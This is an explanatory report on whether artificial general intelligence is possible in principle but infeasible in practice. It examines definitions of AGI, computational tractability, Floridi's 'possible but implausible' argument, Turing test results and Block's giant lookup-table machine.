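# Is artificial general intelligence possible in principle but infeasible in practice? The arguments from computation and data

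## What general intelligence, possibility and feasibility mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system able to handle the full range of cognitive problems that people can handle. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs well on one task or a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess. Some critics accept that AGI is possible in principle, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction, but hold that nobody will build it because the computation, data or understanding it needs is out of practical reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes roughly this view when he calls true AI possible but implausible. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* and offer a mathematical proof that learning human behaviour from data is intractable. They borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point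 that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and that such possibility alone achieves nothing in practice.

A good deal of the dispute turns on what "general" and "feasible" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. They add that people now use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

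Three current definitions of AGI differ widely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and deliberately excludes motor skill and touch. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Physical AI* (2026) proposes Physical AGI as a goal for systems that perceive and act in the physical world. It requires them to act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, without being redesigned for each new task.

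A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A well-educated adult cannot outdo a tax lawyer, a radiologist and a welder each at their own trade, so a machine that matched such an adult would pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test but not meet OpenAI's definition. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57% overall on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale but zero for storing new long-term memories. A later system with the same gap would fail their test but might still meet OpenAI's definition by doing most paid work, if its employer kept good written notes for it. Either machine could lack a body, in which case it would not be a Physical AGI.

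In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those last two scores are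 hard to reconcile with a claim to outperform people at most paid work, although they don't show how people would do on the same tasks.

In a similar comparison on paper, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against five families of definition, and it held only under the one based on task performance. He could not decide the claim under the economic family because he lacked evidence that AI was replacing labour. His evidence is now old, but he is still right that better AI alone will not settle the argument, because the parties are measuring different quantities.

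Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing how *broad* a system's abilities are from how *good* it is at each. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks AGI came with those early models because they were general. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the article, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

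Burnell and colleagues try to avoid the need for a single threshold. They propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the share of those people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each, while one that falls below the median on any faculty is likely to struggle in some real-world situations. This is probably the most useful measure available, though Burnell and colleagues concede that good tests for several faculties, including learning and social cognition, do not yet exist.

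Definitions of AGI have mostly stopped including physical work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an earlier Google DeepMind scheme called Levels of AGI treats physical ability as adding to a system's generality but not as necessary for it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's view that the definition narrowed because robots kept struggling to fold laundry and turn doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer. Most of the arguments about feasibility concern cognition, so "AGI" keeps its cognitive sense from here on unless an author defines it otherwise.

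### Human-like and human-level

*Human-level* means performing as well as people do, by whatever means, while *human-like* means behaving as people do, including making their mistakes. Neither implies the other. A calculator is better than people at arithmetic, but it works differently and never forgets to carry the one. A program that answered every question exactly like a typical six-year-old would be very human-like but couldn't do a lawyer's job.

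The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, draws a related distinction about method. Suppose a function *f* gives a person's response to each situation. A machine *simulates* the person's behaviour if it computes *f* by any method. It *emulates* the behaviour if it computes *f* the way the person does, with the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. Human-level performance requires less than either, since a machine can do as well as a person without giving the same answers. Human ability also varies widely, and Rapaport argues that AGI only has to fall somewhere within that range.

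Van Rooij and colleagues often write "human(-like or -level)" as though it were one target, but the problem they formalise is to find an algorithm whose *behaviour* approximates human behaviour. An obstacle to solving that problem may not prevent a machine from matching human abilities.

### Four grades of possibility

"Possible" can mean at least four things. Something is *logically possible* if it involves no contradiction. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, but a square circle is not. Something is *physically possible* if the laws of nature also allow it. They rule out the spaceship but allow a bridge across the Atlantic.

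The other two grades take resources into account. A task is *computationally* possible, or tractable, if some method completes it in a number of steps that stays manageable as the task grows. Sorting names alphabetically is tractable. Something is *feasible* if builders can achieve it with the time, matter, energy, money and knowledge they can realistically have, as they can when sorting a city's telephone directory.

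Each grade includes the next except for the last two, tractability and feasibility, where a problem can meet either one without the other. Sorting is tractable because the same fast method works for a list of any length, but sorting a list with one entry for every atom in the Earth is infeasible. A problem that is intractable in general can still be feasible at the sizes that matter in practice. Unlike the other grades, feasibility also depends on a date and a budget. When van Rooij and colleagues call AGI infeasible, they mean over the next few decades, and someone who agrees with them about 2040 might disagree about 2140.

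People on both sides confuse one grade of possibility with another. Van Rooij and colleagues accuse the AI industry of assuming that because thought could in theory be explained as computation, engineers can build a thinking machine. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the brain, but Rapaport thinks they show at most that it is practically impossible with current mathematics.

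An older family of arguments denies that machine thought is possible even in principle, and critics who say "possible but infeasible" do not need to take a side on them. John Searle argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a person could pass for a speaker of Chinese by following rules for shuffling Chinese symbols without understanding a word. J. R. Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can equal the mind, because for any given formal system, mathematicians can recognise truths that it cannot prove. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, replies that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that thinking is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

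### Computation, training and data

Van Rooij and colleagues grant *computationalism*, the view that thinking is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. If computationalism is true, then at least one algorithm that produces human behaviour exists, because people already run one. But knowing that an algorithm exists doesn't help anyone find it, and the search might take more time than anyone has.

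In current AI the search takes the form of *training*. A model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Training software feeds the model a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new batches until the errors stop shrinking or the budget runs out. For a large language model, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict what comes next. Engineers choose the model's general design, the data and the measure of error, but they do not program the resulting abilities by hand.

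The examples come from a *distribution*, which gives the probability that a source produces each possible item of data. In van Rooij and colleagues' idealised version, each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer draws as many pairs as the method requires, then tries to produce an algorithm that behaves roughly as a person would across situations.

This report measures text data in tokens and computation in FLOP. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is on average somewhat shorter than a word, since a common word is usually a single token but a rare one may take several. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP count the amount of computation, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP for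 each parameter and each token. A small model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would take two minutes to do this if it wasted none of them.

### Why growth matters more than speed

Computer scientists care less about how long a task takes than about how quickly that time grows with the size of the problem. The same machine, which is about as fast as a leading scientific supercomputer, also illustrates why. Let *n* be the size of the problem, such as the number of items in a list, and suppose one method needs *n*³ steps and another needs 2ⁿ.

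| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at 10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 150 | 3,375,000 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ years |

At *n* = 10 the two methods take almost the same number of steps. At *n* = 100 the *n*³ method needs a million steps, which the machine finishes in a trillionth of a second, while the 2ⁿ method would take longer than recorded history. A machine a thousand times faster lets the *n*³ method handle problems ten times as large in the same time, but it lets the 2ⁿ method handle only about ten more items, because each extra item doubles the work.

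Growth is *polynomial* if the size is raised to a fixed power, as in *n*³, and *exponential* if the size is itself in the power, as in 2ⁿ. A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its size, and *intractable* otherwise. This distinction is rough, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but would be useless, though such cases are rare in practice.

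For many problems, nobody knows whether a feasible method of solution exists. One example is deciding whether any selection from a hundred long whole numbers adds up to exactly a given total. Checking a proposed selection takes one round of addition, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ selections to search. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the time every known method takes still grows exponentially with the count of numbers, provided the numbers are long enough.

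A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, where "quickly" means in polynomial time. Mathematicians usually prove that a new problem is NP-hard by showing how to quickly translate any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then give a fast method for the known one, and therefore for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

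The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has published a proof, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP on the same day that month. Theorists had regarded this analogue as a warm-up for the original problem since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix, needs circuits of additions and multiplications whose size outgrows every polynomial. This is consistent with P ≠ NP but does not prove it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked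 math secrets*, describe rumours that AI companies hold results too dangerous to publish, but rumours are weak evidence. If a fast method were found for every problem with quickly checkable solutions, a proof of NP-hardness would no longer be a reason to think a problem intractable.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If the usual belief is right, no fast method gives the right answer for *every* input, but many inputs may still be easy. For example, if the total in the puzzle above is one of the hundred numbers, reading down the list is enough to solve it.

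## Floridi's argument that true AI is possible but implausible

Luciano Floridi wrote in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) that true AI "is not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He was then at Oxford and now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. He published a version for general readers, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, in the magazine Aeon in 2016 and revised the argument again in 2022.

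Floridi never defines true AI but gives film characters as examples, such as HAL 9000, C-3PO and Samantha, the disembodied voice in *Her*. In the 2022 version, he adds that true AI is also called AGI. The films present these characters as understanding what they say and, for the most part, as conscious. AGI as defined above requires only performance, and some of Floridi's premises make a much stronger case against a machine that understands than against one that only performs.

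The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. True AI involves no contradiction, so it is logically possible. But many absurd things are logically possible too, so this gives no reason to expect it.
2. Nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand very little about their own brains and intelligence.
3. Faster hardware will not make up for that ignorance, because growth that looks exponential can flatten into an S-curve.
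4. The successes of existing AI do not make up for it either. They come from data, memory and a world that people have adapted to machines, and involve no understanding.
5. So true AI is utterly implausible, and people should worry about how they use the technology they have.

Floridi's conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that something is improbable if it is merely logically possible and nobody can identify a way to achieve it. Most of the serious objections concern this assumption.

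### The two "churches"

Floridi argues against two groups, which he mockingly calls churches. The Singularitarians believe that a superintelligence will probably appear in the foreseeable future, that it could well dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this or make sure it turns out well. The AItheists believe true AI cannot exist because computers are only Turing machines, the abstract rule-following devices that mathematicians use to define computation. In their view, such a device handles symbols according to their form, without access to their meaning, so it cannot think, know or be conscious. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) takes the same view, calling the attribution of thought to programs a category mistake and saying that "no amount of computing power can jump the ontological barrier".

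Floridi argues against the AItheists that, as far as anyone knows, the idea of true AI contains no contradiction. He also argues that the Singularitarians have no other support for their view. John Searle, whom Floridi counts among the AItheists, reviewed one of Floridi's books and took him for a believer in true AI. Floridi called this nonsense and said he agreed with much of Searle's position.

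He also tells both groups that they are arguing about nothing, and quotes Alan Turing's 1950 remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". This doesn't fit well with the rest of the essay, because if the question has no meaning, it is hard to see how Floridi can say that true AI is logically possible, or that today's machines are "no cleverer than a toaster". Turing went on to predict that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

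### How much logical possibility is worth

Floridi is right that the absence of a contradiction gives us little reason to take a possibility seriously. He contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". Neither sentence contradicts itself, but only the first describes something worth preparing for. In 2022 he added the example of Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which might be orbiting the sun unseen, though nobody has any reason to believe it is.

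The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016) replied to a newspaper column in which Floridi had made the same argument. It mainly objected that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen. Floridi had granted that from the start, so the objection doesn't address his argument.

A better reply is that true AI has more evidence in its favor than the teapot. Nobody has seen a teapot in orbit, but about eight billion people have general intelligence, and their brains are made of ordinary matter. If brains produce intelligence by physical means, then the laws of nature allow a physical system to be generally intelligent. Floridi moves from logical possibility to implausibility without addressing physical possibility, where the case for AI is much stronger.

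His view also hardened over time. In 2015 he appealed to "the best of our scientific knowledge today", which leaves room for that knowledge to improve. By 2022 he was comparing true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, and he criticised experts for saying "not yet" instead of saying that it will not happen. His premises do not support so strong a comparison. To show that a calculation would outlast the universe, one counts its steps and divides by the speed of the machine. Floridi offers no such count for AI, although van Rooij and colleagues later tried to supply something like one.

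### Does not knowing how make it improbable?

If many capable people have looked for a method for a long time and found nothing, that is evidence that the method is hard to find or doesn't exist. When Floridi wrote in 2015, researchers had been trying to build thinking machines for about sixty years, and their best-known products were chess programs and phone assistants. A sceptic could reasonably cite that record as evidence that true AI is implausible.

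But ignorance can also reflect how little anyone has tried, or how recently the right tools arrived, and then it is weak evidence about the future. Floridi recalls a colleague who argued that people once thought flying impossible and were wrong, so they might be wrong about true AI as well. He answers that the same reasoning would prove that people may become immortal, or anything else. He is right about the form of the argument, but he overlooks that people who doubted flying machines in 1850 already knew that birds could fly.

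In this debate, human brains serve as evidence that people can build intelligence, as birds did for flight. In an interview with three Brazilian philosophers after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi called it a fallacy to reason that people must be able to build whatever nature has built. He said the brain is "a bit like the solar system," which nature made and which people may come to understand fully but will never build.

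The fallacy is real, but building a solar system is a poor comparison for building a brain. People can't build a solar system because they can't supply the material. The sun alone has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs, so people have enough matter and energy to build one. They lack the knowledge. Unlike a shortage of material on the scale of a solar system, a shortage of knowledge can end within a few decades.

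Evolution weakens the premise further, because natural selection produced brains without a theory of intelligence, by keeping the variants that worked over hundreds of millions of years. The existence of brains shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and their evolution shows that blind search can find it given enough time. Neither shows that building it is feasible, because evolution tested an enormous number of animals over their whole lives, and nobody knows how much of that work engineers could skip.

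Machine learning is more relevant evidence because it uses resources that people have. "Nobody knows how to begin" can mean that nobody has a theory of intelligence, or that nobody has a procedure that would produce it. Floridi gives evidence that there is no theory, but his conclusion depends on there being no procedure. Engineers train large models without a theory of intelligence, and often can't say afterwards how a model does what it does. The lack of a theory therefore doesn't show that there is no procedure.

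In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) describes asking ChatGPT for a summary of *The Divine Comedy*. He found it "certainly better than one produced by a mediocre student", though he quibbled over its length and its use of the word "epic". He also wrote that language models now do by statistics what people do by grasping meaning, in ways that neuroscience "has only begun to explore". So by his own account, engineers reproduced the results of a human ability while knowing almost nothing about how humans exercise it. If that can happen with summaries, ignorance of the brain is a weak reason to expect that it won't happen with other cognitive work. That ignorance is still a reasonable argument against anyone who claims to have copied the human mind.

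### Turkeys and the S-curve

Floridi says that singularitarians who run out of other arguments turn to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He answers with a joke from The Economist about extrapolating trends. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and more than 30 pounds in 2014. If that trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000.

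Turkeys will of course stop growing long before then. Floridi's point is that growth often follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve that starts out looking exponential and then levels off. The standard example is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and *t₀* is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before *t₀*, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so a curve at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below. With ordinary measurement error, an observer at that stage could not tell the two apart.

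This is a good objection to anyone who extrapolates from past growth to superintelligence. The Next Web did more or less that when it appealed to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" and called its conclusion common sense.

The objection removes one argument for expecting true AI, but it doesn't make true AI any less likely. For that, Floridi would have to show that the ceiling lies below the level general intelligence requires. This can't be determined from the shape of the curve, because the same early data fit both a low ceiling and a very high one. A turkey also has a single kind of body with fixed biological limits, while engineers can switch to another technology when one stops improving, as Floridi acknowledged in 2022 when he mentioned quantum computing. Determining whether chips are now close to a ceiling requires data about chips.

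### Success in a world adapted to machines

Floridi attributes the successes of AI to what he calls enveloping. Over several decades, people have filled the world with sensors, data and software, so that machines can do well in it without understanding anything. In these surroundings, memory can outperform intelligence at tasks such as landing an aircraft or finding the cheapest fridge. A driverless car relies on satellites, maps and painted lines. Floridi told his interviewers that the same car would go nowhere on an open track in a remote part of Brazil.

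His favourite comparison is with washing up. A guest who sees clean plates can't tell whether Floridi or the dishwasher cleaned them, and it would be silly to conclude that the two work the same way. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he added a million-piece jigsaw puzzle, with a person on one side of a transparent screen and a machine on the other. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* take shape and assumes that whoever is placing the pieces must recognise the sky and the buildings. The machine has only the blank white backs to work from and fits the pieces together by shape.

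These comparisons support the claim that a correct result does not prove understanding, but they don't show that any cognitive result is beyond a machine's reach. The dishwasher gets the plates clean, and in the puzzle the machine finishes the picture. If machines could solve every cognitive problem that people can handle, they would count as AGI under the definition used here, however little they understood. Floridi seems to have seen this, since he wrote in 2022 that if doing more and more things better by processing data is what people mean by thinking, then "we are having a linguistic debate".

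The claim about enveloping is most useful, though, for the prediction it makes. If machines succeed only in environments that people have prepared for them, they should do badly in unfamiliar ones. Results from 2026 are mixed. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the median person on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, whose environments were new to it, and stored answers can't easily explain that result. But those environments are small, digital and free of the mess of a real workplace, and the same model did much worse on AutomationBench. A defender of Floridi could fairly say that the envelope has grown much larger but still exists.

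### The aubergine bet and later Turing tests

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said that many people in AI believed a computer would come close to passing the Turing test within five years. In this test a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Floridi thought people with money at stake were the least suitable people to ask, and he offered a bet. He promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, before 16 July 2018.

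He never had to eat it. At the 2017 contest no program fooled a single judge, and the chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal for best entrant. The organisers were still choosing finalists for the next contest when the deadline passed. Their transcripts, published by Martin (2018) in *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*, give an idea of the standard. Asked whether it consented to having the conversation recorded, one program replied, "really, tell me more." No system passed during the prize's run from 1990 to 2020, according to Jones and Bergen (2024) in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*.

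So Floridi was right about the date, and Schmidt's unnamed experts were wrong. It is less clear what the bet shows about true AI. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, the column that provoked The Next Web, Floridi wrote that a Turing machine lacks the intelligence "even of a mouse". The Next Web objected that he had used one silly answer by one program in the 2014 contest to dismiss the whole field, although that program had scored 107 points out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. This was its best point, because a few bad answers from the chatbots of 2014 were weak evidence about what other methods might achieve later.

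Floridi was still confident in 2022, when he described the Turing Test as a very low bar that no AI had ever cleared. He compared it to a driving test, since anyone who fails is an unsafe driver but someone who passes may be unsafe too. In March 2023 he wrote, "Forget passing the Turing Test."

Two years later a language model passed the test. In *Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. They told some of the models to adopt a particular human character. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had this instruction, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, managed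 23%. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the test conditions justified the paper's title.

The result was open to doubt because the conversations lasted only five minutes and GPT-4.5 fell to 36% without the instruction to play a character. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a replication with 15-minute conversations, which answers the objection about time. The dependence on the prompt is harder to dismiss, and Bergen himself said that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

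In a Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, dealt with this by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to suggest a prompt for the imitator, which they used almost unchanged. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the training data and spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they gave this reason. With only 36 judges, the study can't rule out that people do somewhat better than chance. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which may have helped it. Segersven and Henttonen also note that other versions of the test have given different results,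 and that in an earlier test among rock climbers a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Floridi can accept all of this without contradiction, because he always said passing was not enough to show intelligence. But he had also used the repeated failures as evidence that AI was getting nowhere, and he can no longer do so. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since the models won by making mistakes as people do. If so, the results show that machines can be human-like in conversation, but not whether they are human-level at anything else.

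### Agency without intelligence

Since ChatGPT appeared, Floridi has said less about whether true AI will arrive and more about what existing systems are. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, he argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. Until recently, anything that pursued a task well had at least the intelligence of an animal. A language model understands nothing, in his view, but it improves with feedback, whereas a sea wave affects the world but can't learn to do so more effectively.

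Floridi had defined an agent much earlier, with J. W. Sanders. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises their three conditions: the system and its environment affect each other, the system operates without direct outside control, and it learns from past interactions. The paper notes that an agent need not have a goal, although people usually design artificial systems to pursue one.

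Other critics think Floridi attributes too much agency to machines. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, argues that agency is spread across the whole system rather than existing independently in ChatGPT. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) denies that artificial agents are, or will become, proper agents.

The most important objection for AGI comes from *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), which argues that agency is central to the development of intelligence in both artificial and natural systems. If so, Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence may hold for a thermostat or a chess program but become harder to maintain as systems act over longer periods and in more varied situations. A system that plans, detects its mistakes and adjusts to surprises does much of what people ordinarily call intelligent. Floridi can still say that it lacks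 understanding, but he then needs a test for understanding that does not depend on what the system can do.

In 2023, Floridi cited ChatGPT's errors as signs that it understood nothing. It struggled with simple mathematics and gave a foolish answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. If the earlier errors were evidence against understanding, their disappearance should be some evidence for it, unless no performance can be evidence about understanding, in which case the errors were not evidence either.

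The Brazilian interviewers asked Floridi whether generative AI had changed his 2015 view. He said the problem had got worse. Claims about superintelligence came with "no control, no experiments, no margin of error" and no timeline, and the people making them now had companies to promote. To show how limited AI was, he described a chess program that keeps playing while the building burns down. The example fits a chess program well enough, but the question was about generative models, which people can ask about fires as well as chess.

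He has kept to this position since. When Public Seminar asked him in 2025 whether Searle's criticism of AI still stood, he answered, "Absolutely." The introduction to Fontevecchia's interview with him, *Luciano Floridi* (2026), sums up his view as being that AI acts and produces effects without understanding anything. Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026) reports that the fears he takes seriously concern control, data and the environment. In Combate Racismo Ambiental's *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), a Portuguese version of another interview, he describes the change AI represents as surprising but still refuses to call it intelligence.

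This support for Searle is in tension with Floridi's first premise. If Searle is right that no program is enough for understanding, and true AI has to understand, then no program could amount to true AI, which makes it impossible rather than just implausible. In the Brazilian interview Floridi went further and called "artificial intelligence" a contradiction in terms, like a happily married bachelor. About a year earlier, he had used happily married bachelors as his example of something logically impossible, to explain why true AI was *not* logically impossible. Taken literally, the interview remark would make him an AItheist, but he was speaking off the cuff and may only have meant that the label doesn't suit present systems.

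## Why a giant lookup table is possible but not feasible

Floridi compared true AI to a calculation that would outlast the universe, but he never counted the steps. The count is easy for a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It would pass an hour-long Turing test with no intelligence. Such a machine is logically possible, but simple arithmetic shows how far it is from anything people could build.

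### Block's machine

Block starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number of these is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. A large team of programmers reads them all and keeps the ones where the second party's remarks make sense, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. The machine stores these on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the second line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with the three lines so far and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

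The list covers everything the judge could type, so the machine always has a sensible reply. But it only looks replies up, and if it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he uses it to attack the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to behave sensibly. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a concept means, so his argument doesn't require the machine to be feasible.

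A giant lookup table for an hour-long conversation isn't feasible because it would have to cover too many possible conversations. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for the hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations.

Counting characters gives a similar figure for a much shorter exchange. With 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, strings of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store a whole conversation, there would be too few atoms to store every possible conversation longer than 54 characters, or about ten words.

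Most of those strings are gibberish, so the comparison is a little unfair. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per character, because earlier letters make the next one easy to guess. On that estimate, about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the strings read as English. Block also described a smaller machine that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of entries then depends only on the judge's half of the conversation, and 500 characters of plausible English give about 2⁵⁰⁰ entries.

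| What the table covers | Entries |
|---|---|
| Every string of 1,000 characters | about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ |
| Only strings that read as English | about 10³⁰¹ |
| One reply to each plausible remark by the judge | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| *Atoms in the observable universe, for comparison* | *about 10⁸⁰* |

Even the leanest table needs more than 10⁷⁰ entries for every atom, and 1,000 characters is only about a minute of speech.

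Block wondered whether the machine might be physically possible after all, since its tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies that current physics rules this out. Under the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. The limit for the whole universe is about 10¹²⁰ bits.

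### What a small machine has to do

Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that its size makes it infeasible. A table that covers conversations carrying *b* bits of information needs around 2ᵇ entries, so a store of *S* bits can cover conversations of only about log₂ *S* bits. A store of 10¹²⁰ bits covers about 400 bits of conversation, or 80 words. Shieber's main calculation generously assumes 10²⁰⁰ bits, which still covers less than a minute of talk. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover about four minutes. His later paper, *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (2014), lowers the limit further by accounting for communication time.

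So no physical machine can hold a prepared reply to everything a judge might say over several minutes. A single good conversation doesn't rule out a lookup table, though, since a small table might contain that one. Shieber therefore tests the machine on a random sample of lines of questioning. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines, the chance that it succeeds on more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing almost certainly has a general ability, and that ability must fit in the available space.

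Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes the same point with addition. He imagines someone in a room who can't add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One book in the room gives the total for every possible list, and the person only has to look it up. That book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. A second book, the size of a pamphlet, contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from the right and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add and isn't faking it.

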